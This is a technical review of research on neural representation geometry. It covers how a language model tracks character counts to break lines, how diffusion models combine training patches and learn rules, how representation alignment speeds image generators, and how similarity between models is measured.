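Many emails, court rulings and source files break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to work out whether the next word fits on the current line. It receives only a series of token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths, and it has to infer the line width from the earlier lines.

The study's main example limits each line to 50 characters. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters, leaving room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten, including the space before it and the full stop, so the model should predict a newline, the token that ends a line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin.", which needs only five and would fit.

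The earlier lines don't fully determine the limit. The first is 49 characters long, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum." would just fit. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model uses the lengths of the earlier lines as an approximate guide, but they did not determine how well it handles this uncertainty.

For the measurements, the researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

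### Adding up the tokens

Haiku counts characters starting from the length of each token, which its embeddings already contain. The average embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters form a rough circle with an added ripple, and three principal components account for 70% of their variance.

Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a position in the line. Each head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention still on the newline roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The head multiplies this estimate by the typical token length, about four characters, and corrects the result if the recent tokens are unusually long or short.

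Suppose the example line has eight tokens: "element", "with", "atomic", "number", "13", a comma, "also" and "called". With their spaces, their lengths are 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7, for a total of 42. An estimate of four characters per token would give only 32, so correcting for token length matters. One head that Gurnee and colleagues describe in detail attends to the newline for about four tokens, and during that time its output favours counts of 5 to 20. After that, its default is about 40. Short tokens shift its output towards counts of 10 to 35, and long tokens shift it in the opposite direction.

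No single attention head gives an accurate count. In the first layer, each important head's output lies roughly along one straight line, and only the sum of several outputs forms a curve. Together, five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The researchers left the feed-forward blocks out of this account because attention affects the count about four times as much.

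### The shape of the count

For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the representations after the first few layers. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form a curve like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. Researchers call this curve a count manifold.

A linear probe also predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that one direction is enough to represent it. As with the years, a linear probe can read a steadily rising number off a bent curve. When the researchers instead trained a separate probe for each of the 150 counts, the typical error was about five characters, so the representation is precise but not exact.

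A crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers together, revealed the curve. Ten of its 10 million atoms respond smoothly to position in the line. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the character count grows. Usually two of the ten are active at a time, and a weighted sum of all ten closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks near each atom.

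### Why not a straight line?

The simplest way to encode a count would be along one direction, with the vector for 150 being 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Vectors for neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to tell them apart despite noise, so the vectors for high counts would have to be very long. Transformers also rescale their vectors before each block, which removes much of the difference in length.

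At the other extreme, each count could have its own direction. Any two counts would then be easy to tell apart, but the code would use 150 dimensions. The vector for 42 would also be no more similar to the vector for 43 than to the one for 120, so a small error in the count would produce an unrelated vector.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between saving dimensions and keeping neighbouring counts far apart. On a circle of radius 1 where 160 characters make a full turn, each character adds 2.25 degrees, and neighbouring counts are 0.039 apart. We can add a second circle on which the count turns twice as fast and a third on which it turns three times as fast, and shrink all three so that the whole vector still has length 1. The count then uses six dimensions. The curve bends more and is longer, so neighbouring counts are 0.085 apart, more than twice as far.

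The drawback of the extra bends is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. In this example, the cosine between two counts drops to −0.44 when they are about 33 characters apart, then rises back to about zero at 56. Haiku's vectors show the same pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The cosine is high for nearby counts, negative for more distant ones, and positive again for still more distant ones.

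The researchers reproduced the ringing in two ways. In one, they specified an ideal table of similarities for points on a circle, with each point similar only to its neighbours, and computed its best five-dimensional approximation. In the other, they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. Both produced a rippled curve. This supports their claim that ripples are the best use of limited dimensions if the model needs to keep neighbours similar and everything else apart. It doesn't show that training optimises for this goal, and similar ripples in the vectors for years can come from word statistics alone.

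### Rotating the curve to find the edge

The newline tokens hold a second curve, which represents the width of the line each one ended. The model compares the two curves using attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads.

An attention head attends most to the tokens whose key vectors have a large inner product with the current token's query vector. A boundary head's weights rotate the count curve relative to the width curve, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, the probe vector for a count is most similar to the one for the same width, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterward, it is most similar to the one for a width a few characters larger, with a cosine close to 1. A random head in the same layer produces almost no such alignment.

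The three circles show how this works. Let $c$ be the count, $w$ the width and $\delta$ the number of characters by which the head shifts the count. The rotation turns the first circle by $2.25\delta$ degrees, the second by twice that and the third by three times that. The inner product of query and key is then

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{n=1}^{3}\cos\frac{2\pi n\,(w-c-\delta)}{160}$$

This depends only on $w - c$, the characters remaining, so the same head works for every line width. It is largest when $\delta$ characters remain. The table gives the score for a width of 50 and a shift of 8.

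| Count | Characters remaining | Score with one circle | Score with three circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.65 | −0.12 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 42 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The extra circles make the peak narrower, so the head attends to the newline mainly when the edge is near. Haiku's curve is only approximately a set of circles, partly because its counts get closer together towards the end of the range. But waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number of directions.

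With a single direction for each quantity, the head could only multiply the count by the width. A count of 42 would then score 2,100 with a width of 50 and 3,360 with a width of 80, so the score would be higher with 38 characters remaining than with 8. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason for using a curve. It applies only to comparisons made through attention scores, because a head could also copy the width to the current token, where a later layer could subtract the count. The need for fine resolution is therefore the more general argument for a curve.

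### Several heads and the next word

A single boundary head can't distinguish some counts of characters remaining, such as 15 and 1, which have the same score in the table. A second head with a shift of 15 would separate them, with scores of 1.00 and 0.41. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different shift. One head's output is almost the same for 5 and 17 characters remaining, another's varies most between 10 and 20, and the third's varies most between 5 and 15. Their outputs sum to an evenly spaced curve for the characters remaining, and two principal components account for 92% of its variance.

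By about 90% of the way through the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. The curve for each is only slightly bent, since it covers a much smaller range than the full count. If we treat each curve as a single axis, "aluminum." in the example is the point $(8, 10)$ and "tin." is $(8, 5)$. The model should break the line if the second number is larger than the first, so a straight boundary separates the two cases.

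Gurnee and colleagues fitted a boundary of this kind to the averages in three dimensions and tested it on real tokens. The boundary reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that in 91% of comparisons, a random place where the line should break scores higher than a random place where it shouldn't. Some errors occur because Haiku predicts a different word from the one that follows.

The researchers compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. They found no sign that the model goes further and shifts to the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit.

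### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers removed the count subspace from one early layer and, for comparison, a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. Removing the subspace for the characters remaining had the same effect.

They then changed the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for a different one, at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Replacing only the six-dimensional part changed whether Haiku broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the removal, because the result depended on which count they inserted.

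The researchers also disrupted the count by changing only the text. Some counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in records of changes to source code they attend instead to "@@", which marks where a new section starts. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and Haiku no longer predicted a newline. Inserting "@@" also disrupted Haiku's answers when they asked it which of two lines was shorter.

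To check whether any odd insertion would do this, they tried 180 pairs of characters at the same two places. Haiku originally gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. A few, mostly pairs common in code or used as separators, such as ">>", lowered it substantially. The pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more. This correlation fits the proposed mechanism, although an unusual pair may also affect the prediction in other ways.

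### What the account cost and left out

The researchers first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They were looking for a single direction, didn't distinguish the count from the line width, and didn't expect the width to be present only at the newlines. The crosscoder's atoms gave them a starting point, but dozens of these atoms seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on text wrapped at known widths.

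Gurnee and colleagues could generate 150 evenly spaced character counts and average the model's representations for each because a program can count characters and rewrap text at will. Nobody could do this for a concept such as sarcasm. The researchers describe their geometric analysis as an existence proof rather than a general recipe, and they call for methods that would find such curves automatically.

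The researchers also don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest line or an average that favours recent ones. They did not study documents whose width changes, or cases where several words of different lengths are plausible. They think the straight boundary is only part of the final decision, because a word may consist of several tokens and the model has to allow for all of them.

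### Other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on models with public weights, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged, and how well a linear probe recovered the count at the best layer.

| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
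|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Haiku is therefore not the only model with a count manifold, though the others represent it most clearly in later layers. The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, which T-Tech attributes mainly to differences in training data. The two Pythia models had almost the same probe accuracy, but one predicted nearly twice as many newlines as the other, so a count that a probe can read is evidently not enough for good line breaks. T-Tech did not test whether any of these models use the curve or whether their attention heads rotate it.

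How clear the curve looks can also be a poor guide to where to intervene. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22, although interventions on the count subspace had stronger effects in layers 0 to 5.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves for other ordered quantities in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. A single component accounted for over 90% of the variance among the averages for the depth of nested brackets and for the column of a table. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the component may mostly separate depth 0 from the rest. Indentation in Python code needed two or three components, and the size of numbers in text formed no orderly curve. Some of Qwen's attention heads rearranged the indentation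 values while keeping their order, as the boundary heads do in Haiku, but the Gemma models showed much less of this.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed the curve while training a small transformer on text with one fixed line width. Accurate line breaks and the count manifold appeared together, in a fairly sudden transition. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape.

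Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in an open model, in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found a helix for the count, with 96.8% of the variance in three components. Removing those components sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random directions had little effect.

Todd and colleagues then trained a small addition to Llama's weights to bring the count representations closer to an ideal helix, without scoring the model's predictions. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Month arithmetic gave a similar result. Training Llama's number circles towards their ideal shape raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3% on questions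 with steps of up to 95 months, while copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. Training towards the ideal shape must therefore have changed something else that the model uses, outside the coordinates the researchers had chosen to shape.

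## Image generators: similarity between images and between patches

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. The similarity between a noisy picture and each training picture determines what an ideal diffusion model would produce, and the similarity among patches of a single picture affects how quickly a real model learns.

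### The ideal denoiser

Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise of strength $\sigma$ to every pixel of a picture and training a network to estimate the original with the smallest possible squared error. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, runs the network to estimate the clean picture, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats with less noise.

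Treat a picture as a vector $x$ of pixel values. Any of the training pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ could be the original behind a noisy input. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by the probability that each one is the original. For normally distributed noise, this gives

$$D(x, \sigma) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

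If the training pictures, treated as vectors, all have the same length, the weights are a softmax of the inner products $x \cdot x_i/\sigma^2$, like a text model's probabilities.

Suppose each picture has a single pixel and the training set consists of the values 0 and 1. An input of 0.6 has a squared distance of 0.36 from 0 and 0.16 from 1. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the weight on 1 is $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times the weight on 0, so the output is about 0.60. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the ratio is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, so the output is almost exactly 1.

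To generate a value, we can start at 0.6 with $\sigma = 0.5$. At each step, we halve the noise and move halfway to the current estimate.

| Noise σ | Current value | Estimate of the clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| 0.25 | 0.599 | 0.831 |
| 0.125 | 0.715 | 1.000 |
| 0.0625 | 0.857 | 1.000 |

The value ends at 1, but it would end at 0 if it started below 0.5. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the process as positive feedback. As the sample gets closer to one training picture, that picture's weight grows and pulls the sample closer still. A diffusion model that fitted its training objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training data. Real models sometimes copy training pictures but also produce many new ones, so they must fall short of the objective in some useful way.

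### Comparing patches instead of whole pictures

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the explanation in the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in a picture. The network therefore estimates each pixel only from the pixels around it (locality). Shifting the input also shifts the output by the same amount (equivariance), so the network has no direct information about where in the picture a pixel is.

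They then derived the best possible denoiser under these limits. They state it as a score, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable, and *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) translates their result into the denoiser form used here. Let $x_{\Omega}$ be the square patch of the noisy picture around one pixel, and let $p$ run over every patch of that size in the training pictures. The estimate for the pixel is

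$$\frac{\sum_p p_0\, e^{-\|x_{\Omega} - p\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_p e^{-\|x_{\Omega} - p\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $p_0$ is the central pixel of patch $p$. This is the ideal denoiser again, but with patches in place of pictures. Each part of the sample settles on its own training patch, and distant parts can settle on patches from different pictures. With equivariance but not locality, the model could only produce shifted copies of training pictures. With locality but not equivariance, it could combine patches from different pictures, but each patch would have to stay in its original position.

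Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. They prove that each pixel of a finished sample equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around it. In this example, each pixel must then have the majority color of its patch. A sample can't contain a single white pixel on a black background, because eight of the nine pixels in that pixel's patch are black. It can contain a white stripe two pixels wide, because the patch around each pixel in the stripe has six white pixels. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels wide already allow about 4.9 million different 32-by-32 pictures when the edges wrap around.

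### How well the patch theory predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the resulting images. They used two convolutional designs, ResNet and U-Net. The table gives the median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Training pictures | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
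| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed comparison, but its abstract gives 0.94 to 0.96 for the best model on each dataset. The formula predicts individual pictures, which is much harder than matching the general look of a network's output. However, the researchers fitted the patch size at each noise level to match the trained networks. The patches are large at first and shrink to less than about five pixels across near the end.

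The shrinking patches also explain why the networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of fault in image generators. Late in the process, each region develops into a leg or background without any information about how many legs the rest of the picture has. The formula made the same mistakes when it started from the same noise.

Position matters more for faces, where eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture. For faces, the version of the theory without equivariance predicted the U-Net best (see table for its score). A U-Net can determine a pixel's position from the whole picture, while the ResNet's estimate for a pixel depends on at most a 17-by-17 patch of the 32-by-32 picture.

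This also means the network's design can't fully explain locality. The U-Net could have used the whole picture on every dataset, yet on the other three the local, equivariant formula predicted its output well. The pictures themselves may favour local denoising, since distant pixels often add little information about a pixel's value.

The theory is less accurate for networks with attention, which can combine information from any two places in a picture. Kamb and Ganguli applied it unchanged to a publicly available U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR10. The median $r^2$ over 100 pictures was 0.77, against 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In most cases, the network seemed to turn the formula's patchwork into a recognisable object, often by separating it from a smoother background. In others, it produced a coherent picture that looked little like the prediction. Kamb and Ganguli leave a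 theory of attention to future work, which is a large gap because many current generators are transformers.

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the patch weights to estimate which training images influenced a generated one, without retraining the model or examining its gradients.

### Learning a rule that similarity does not reveal

In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained diffusion transformers, which do have attention, on pictures that follow a rule that makes similarity misleading. Each picture had 36 black or white pixels, divided into equal-sized groups, and each group had to contain an even number of black pixels (even parity). Changing any single pixel breaks the rule, so the pictures most similar to a valid one are all invalid.

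The training set had 4,096 pictures. The counts in the table follow from the design of the task.

| Pixels per group | Possible valid groups | Groups in the training set | Possible valid pictures | Did the models learn the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 49,152 | 17 million | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 36,864 | 134 million | Yes |
| 6 | 32 | 24,576 | 1.1 billion | Unreliably |
| 9 | 256 | 16,384 | 4.3 billion | No |
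| 12 | 2,048 | 12,288 | 8.6 billion | No |
| 18 | 131,072 | 8,192 | 17 billion | No |

Wang and colleagues found little evidence that the models invented new groups. For groups of up to 12 pixels, most of the valid groups in generated pictures also occurred in the training set. For larger groups, chance could explain most of the remaining valid ones, since half of all random groups have even parity. They conclude that new valid pictures come mainly from recombining memorised groups.

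For small groups, however, this evidence doesn't show whether the models memorised the groups or learned the rule. With four pixels per group, the training set contains all eight valid groups thousands of times, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would produce only groups it had seen in training. Even with 12 pixels, more than 99% of the valid groups should occur in the training set. The results for 18 pixels are more informative, because at least 94% of the valid groups were absent from the training set, and the models produced valid groups only slightly more often than chance.

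The timing of training helps explain which rules the models learned. Learning the rule took about 1,000 steps for groups of two pixels, 10,000 for three and 100,000 for four. The models began copying training pictures after roughly $35N^{1.14}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of training pictures, almost regardless of the rule. This gives about 95,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and 460,000 for 4,096. With six pixels per group, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 pictures therefore began copying before they could learn the rule, while models trained on 4,096 or more learned it.

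Wang and colleagues also examined where denoising ends when it starts from different noisy inputs. Early in training, it could end at any pattern of black and white pixels, valid or not. Once a model had learned the rule, a larger share of the inputs ended at valid pictures. Much later, inputs that were closer to other valid pictures began to end at training pictures. At that stage the network was becoming more like the ideal denoiser, which can end only at training pictures.

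A rule isn't hard to learn just because it involves many pixels. The models learned to put a fixed number of black pixels in the whole picture about as quickly as they learned parity for groups of two. A count is a sum over pixels, whereas parity depends on the product of all the pixel values in a group. Text-style transformers that generated the pixels one at a time also learned the rule first and copied later, but they reached both stages much sooner.

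### Borrowing patch vectors from an image encoder

Large image generators can learn faster if researchers also train the models' internal patch vectors directly. SiT, a family of diffusion transformers, divides a compressed version of a 256-by-256-pixel picture into 256 patches, each with its own vector. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) found in *Representation Alignment for Generation* that these vectors contain information about what is in the picture, but less than the vectors of DINOv2. Meta trained DINOv2 without labels as an image encoder, a network that produces representations of pictures but doesn't generate pictures.

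Their method, representation alignment (REPA), trains the generator to match the encoder. The encoder receives the clean picture and produces a vector $y_n$ for each patch. The generator receives the noisy version, and a small extra network converts its vector for the same patch, taken from an early layer, into a prediction $h_n$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoising}} - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos(y_n, h_n)$$

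where $N$ is the number of patches and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5. The encoder and the extra network are needed only during training.

Researchers usually measure the results by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of another network's representations of generated and real pictures; a lower FID is better. After 400,000 training steps, the largest SiT model had an FID of 17.2 without REPA and 7.9 with it. Without REPA, its FID was still 8.3 after 7 million steps, hence the claim that REPA makes training more than 17.5 times faster.

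The benefit is smaller with classifier-free guidance, a common sampling method that strengthens the influence of the requested category. With guidance, the original model had an FID of 2.06, and REPA reached 1.96 after a seventh as much training and 1.80 after training longer.

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) scored REPA models by how closely each image's nearest neighbours in the model matched those in the encoder. Models with closer matches also had better FIDs. This correlation is only weak evidence that a closer match improves FID, because Yu and colleagues found that agreement with DINOv2 increases with model size and training time even without REPA.

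### Global information or spatial structure

Yu and colleagues thought that REPA worked best with encoders whose vectors contain the most information about a picture's subject, which they measured by how accurately a linear probe could name the subject. In their results, however, probe accuracy and picture quality sometimes moved in opposite directions. Applying REPA at layer 16 instead of layer 8 raised a probe's accuracy on the generator from 68.1% to 71.1%, but worsened the FID from 10.0 to 12.1.

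Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, tested 27 encoders and found that a different property predicted the FID much better. They call it spatial structure, meaning the pattern of similarities among the patches of one picture. Their simplest measure, LDS, is the average cosine similarity between nearby patches minus the average between distant ones:

$$\text{LDS} = \text{mean}_{\,d(t,t') < r}\cos(y_t, y_{t'}) - \text{mean}_{\,d(t,t') \ge r}\cos(y_t, y_{t'})$$

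Here $d$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two different patches, and $r$ is half the height of the grid of patches. The final score is the average over many pictures.

For example, suppose a row has two patches of sky followed by two of grass, each represented by a vector of length one. The cosine is 0.9 between patches of the same kind and 0.2 between sky and grass. If $r = 2$, the three neighbouring pairs average 0.67 and the more distant pairs average 0.2, so the LDS is 0.47. Adding the same unit vector to all four patches, at right angles to all of them, represents the subject of the whole picture. This raises the cosines to 0.95 and 0.6 and halves the LDS to 0.23, so information shared by all the patches makes them harder to tell apart.

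Across the 27 encoders, probe accuracy had a correlation with FID of only 0.26 in magnitude, compared with 0.85 for LDS and 0.85 to 0.89 for three other measures of spatial structure. PE-Core-G had a probe accuracy of 82.8% but gave an FID of 32.3 after 100,000 steps. PE-Spatial-B, a much smaller encoder derived from it, had an accuracy of 53.1% and gave an FID of about 21. SAM2-S also gave a better FID than PE-Core-G, with an accuracy of only about 24%. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptions of local image patterns from 1999 and 2005, gave better results than training without REPA.

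Encoders differ in many ways, so the correlations alone don't show that spatial structure causes the improvement. Singh and colleagues therefore changed the patch vectors of a single encoder, DINOv2. As they added more of its summary vector for the whole image to every patch vector, probe accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4.

They also made the opposite change in iREPA, a version of REPA that subtracts a multiple of the average patch vector from each patch and rescales the result. iREPA also replaces REPA's extra network with a convolutional layer, which preserves more of the contrast between patches. The table gives the FID of the largest SiT model without guidance.

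| Encoder | REPA, 100,000 steps | iREPA, 100,000 steps | REPA, 400,000 steps | iREPA, 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 19.3 | 16.9 | 7.76 | 7.52 |
| DINOv3-B | 21.4 | 16.2 | 8.10 | 7.13 |
| WebSSL-1B | 25.5 | 16.6 | 9.39 | 7.48 |
| PE-Core-G | 32.3 | 18.1 | 10.4 | 7.78 |

The gain is largest for encoders that did badly with ordinary REPA, and it shrinks as training continues. For DINOv2-B with guidance, the difference after 400,000 steps is only 1.98 versus 1.93. These experiments show that the spatial structure of the training target affects how fast a generator learns. Singh and colleagues did not intervene on the similarities among the generator's own patches, so their results don't show how the finished generator uses them.

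Another approach is to train on the similarities directly. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) argues that REPA's patch-by-patch loss can't fully capture spatial structure, and reports that adding a loss for that structure lowered FID from 7.9 to 7.2. Matching every patch perfectly would also reproduce all the similarities between patches, so the problem arises only because real matches are imperfect. If two target vectors have a cosine of 0.5 and each prediction has a cosine of 0.9 with its target, the cosine between the predictions could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.99.

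The choice of encoder also matters when generating satellite images. In *TerraDiT* (2026), REPA with some satellite-image encoders gave worse results than no REPA.

### Separating the picture from its patches

Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, tested global information and spatial structure separately. After scaling every patch vector to length one, they wrote it as the average over the picture plus the patch's difference from that average, $y_n = \bar{y} + \tilde{y}_n$, and did the same for the generator's predictions. The differences sum to zero, so REPA's similarity splits exactly into two parts:

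$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n y_n \cdot h_n = \bar{y}\cdot\bar{h} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \tilde{y}_n\cdot\tilde{h}_n$$

They trained a small SiT model for 50,000 steps on each part alone. Matching only the averages improved the FID by 9.7 points. Matching only the differences improved it by 20.1 points to 73.9, slightly better than the 77.7 from the full REPA loss. This result agrees with Singh and colleagues' conclusion, but it comes from early in training.

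Global information was much more useful as an input. Ji and colleagues gave the generator the average patch vector of the clean picture as an extra token and kept the ordinary REPA loss. After 400,000 training steps, adding the token had lowered the FID from 24.4 to 9.3 for the small model and from 7.9 to 3.0 for the largest. When the noise is strong, the generator can't recover the subject from the noisy picture, and the token supplies it. The token also helped the generator learn the differences between patches, even though it contains no information about them.

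When the model generates a new picture, it has no clean picture to average, so a separate small model has to produce the token. These tokens vary less than those of real pictures, which makes the results slightly less varied. Changing the token but keeping the same starting noise changes the layout and the subject's pose, while changing the noise mostly affects details such as texture.

A global training target can still help in other settings. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) trained a text-to-image model to produce matching summary vectors for two noisy versions of the same picture, in addition to a patch-level target. This lowered the FID from 2.517 to 2.369 but hardly changed how well the pictures matched their descriptions.

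## Comparing models: what similarity scores show and hide

Researchers measure how closely two networks, such as a diffusion transformer and DINOv2, resemble each other by giving both the same inputs and comparing which inputs each network represents as similar. They can't compare the vectors entry by entry, because one model may use 1,024 numbers and another 4,096, and even models of the same width have unrelated coordinates.

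### Three ways to compare two models

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two models by measuring the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlating the two sets of distances. Many researchers use a rank correlation, so that only the order of the distances matters.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares Gram matrices. After subtracting the average vector from each model's representations, let $K$ and $L$ be the two models' Gram matrices. In its linear form,

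$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's vectors doesn't change it. Large entries affect the score most, so the directions with the most variance largely determine it.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest inputs. For each input $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in models A and B. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

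$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

The three measures can give very different scores for the same pair of models. Suppose two models represent each of six pictures, two each of cats, dogs and cars, by a single number. Model A puts the cats at −1, the dogs at 0 and the cars at 1. Model B puts the dogs at −1, the cats at 0 and the cars at 1. In both models, each picture's nearest neighbour is the other picture of the same kind, so the overlap for $k = 1$ is 1, the maximum. But RSA gives only 0.38 and CKA 0.25, because the dogs are closer to the cars in model A, while the cats are closer in model B.

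### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality", whatever their training objective and whether they learn from text or images. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Text and images correspond to the shadows, and a model that learns enough about either should recover the same world behind them.

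Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another closely, while the weak ones varied more. To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then measured how much each picture's nearest neighbours overlapped with its caption's, using $k = 10$. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the missing 8.4 neighbours are due to noise or a real difference.

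Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so the range open to general models is narrower. If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to get close to it. Training also favours simple solutions, and the researchers argue that this bias becomes stronger as models grow.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" explains where models are heading by extending word2vec's link to pointwise mutual information (PMI) to contrastive networks, which also learn to tell real pairs from random ones, but with observations such as pictures in place of words. The ideal inner product is again the pair's PMI plus a constant. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and exactly one caption, two pictures would occur together exactly as often as their captions. The PMI tables for pictures and captions would then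 be identical, and so would the ideal Gram matrices, apart from the constant. In a real example, the co-occurrence of colors in small photographs and the representations of language models give roughly the same arrangement of colors, which resembles the way people perceive them.

The assumption of one picture per caption is false in general. Huh and colleagues mention that a sentence can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and that no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the information that pictures and text share to limit how far the models can converge.

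*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a related theorem for networks that learn from pairs of views of the same thing. If text and images depict one world, and the training pairs in both relate the same states of that world, then the two training problems have the same solution up to a rotation. The paper also reports that the right kind of pairs matters more than scale. Training on such pairs needed 21.6 million samples to reach the alignment that next-token prediction reached with 900 million, and an encoder with 109 million parameters beat language models 660 times larger. If this is right, language models converge slowly towards vision models partly because of how they learn, and making them larger is an inefficient way to speed up the convergence.

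### Translating without a dictionary

If two models arrange the same texts in the same shape, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does this with a method called vec2vec, which uses small networks to convert each model's vectors into and out of a common space. Training uses no matched pairs. A method of this kind can instead require, among other things, that a vector translated into the other model's space and back returns to where it started.

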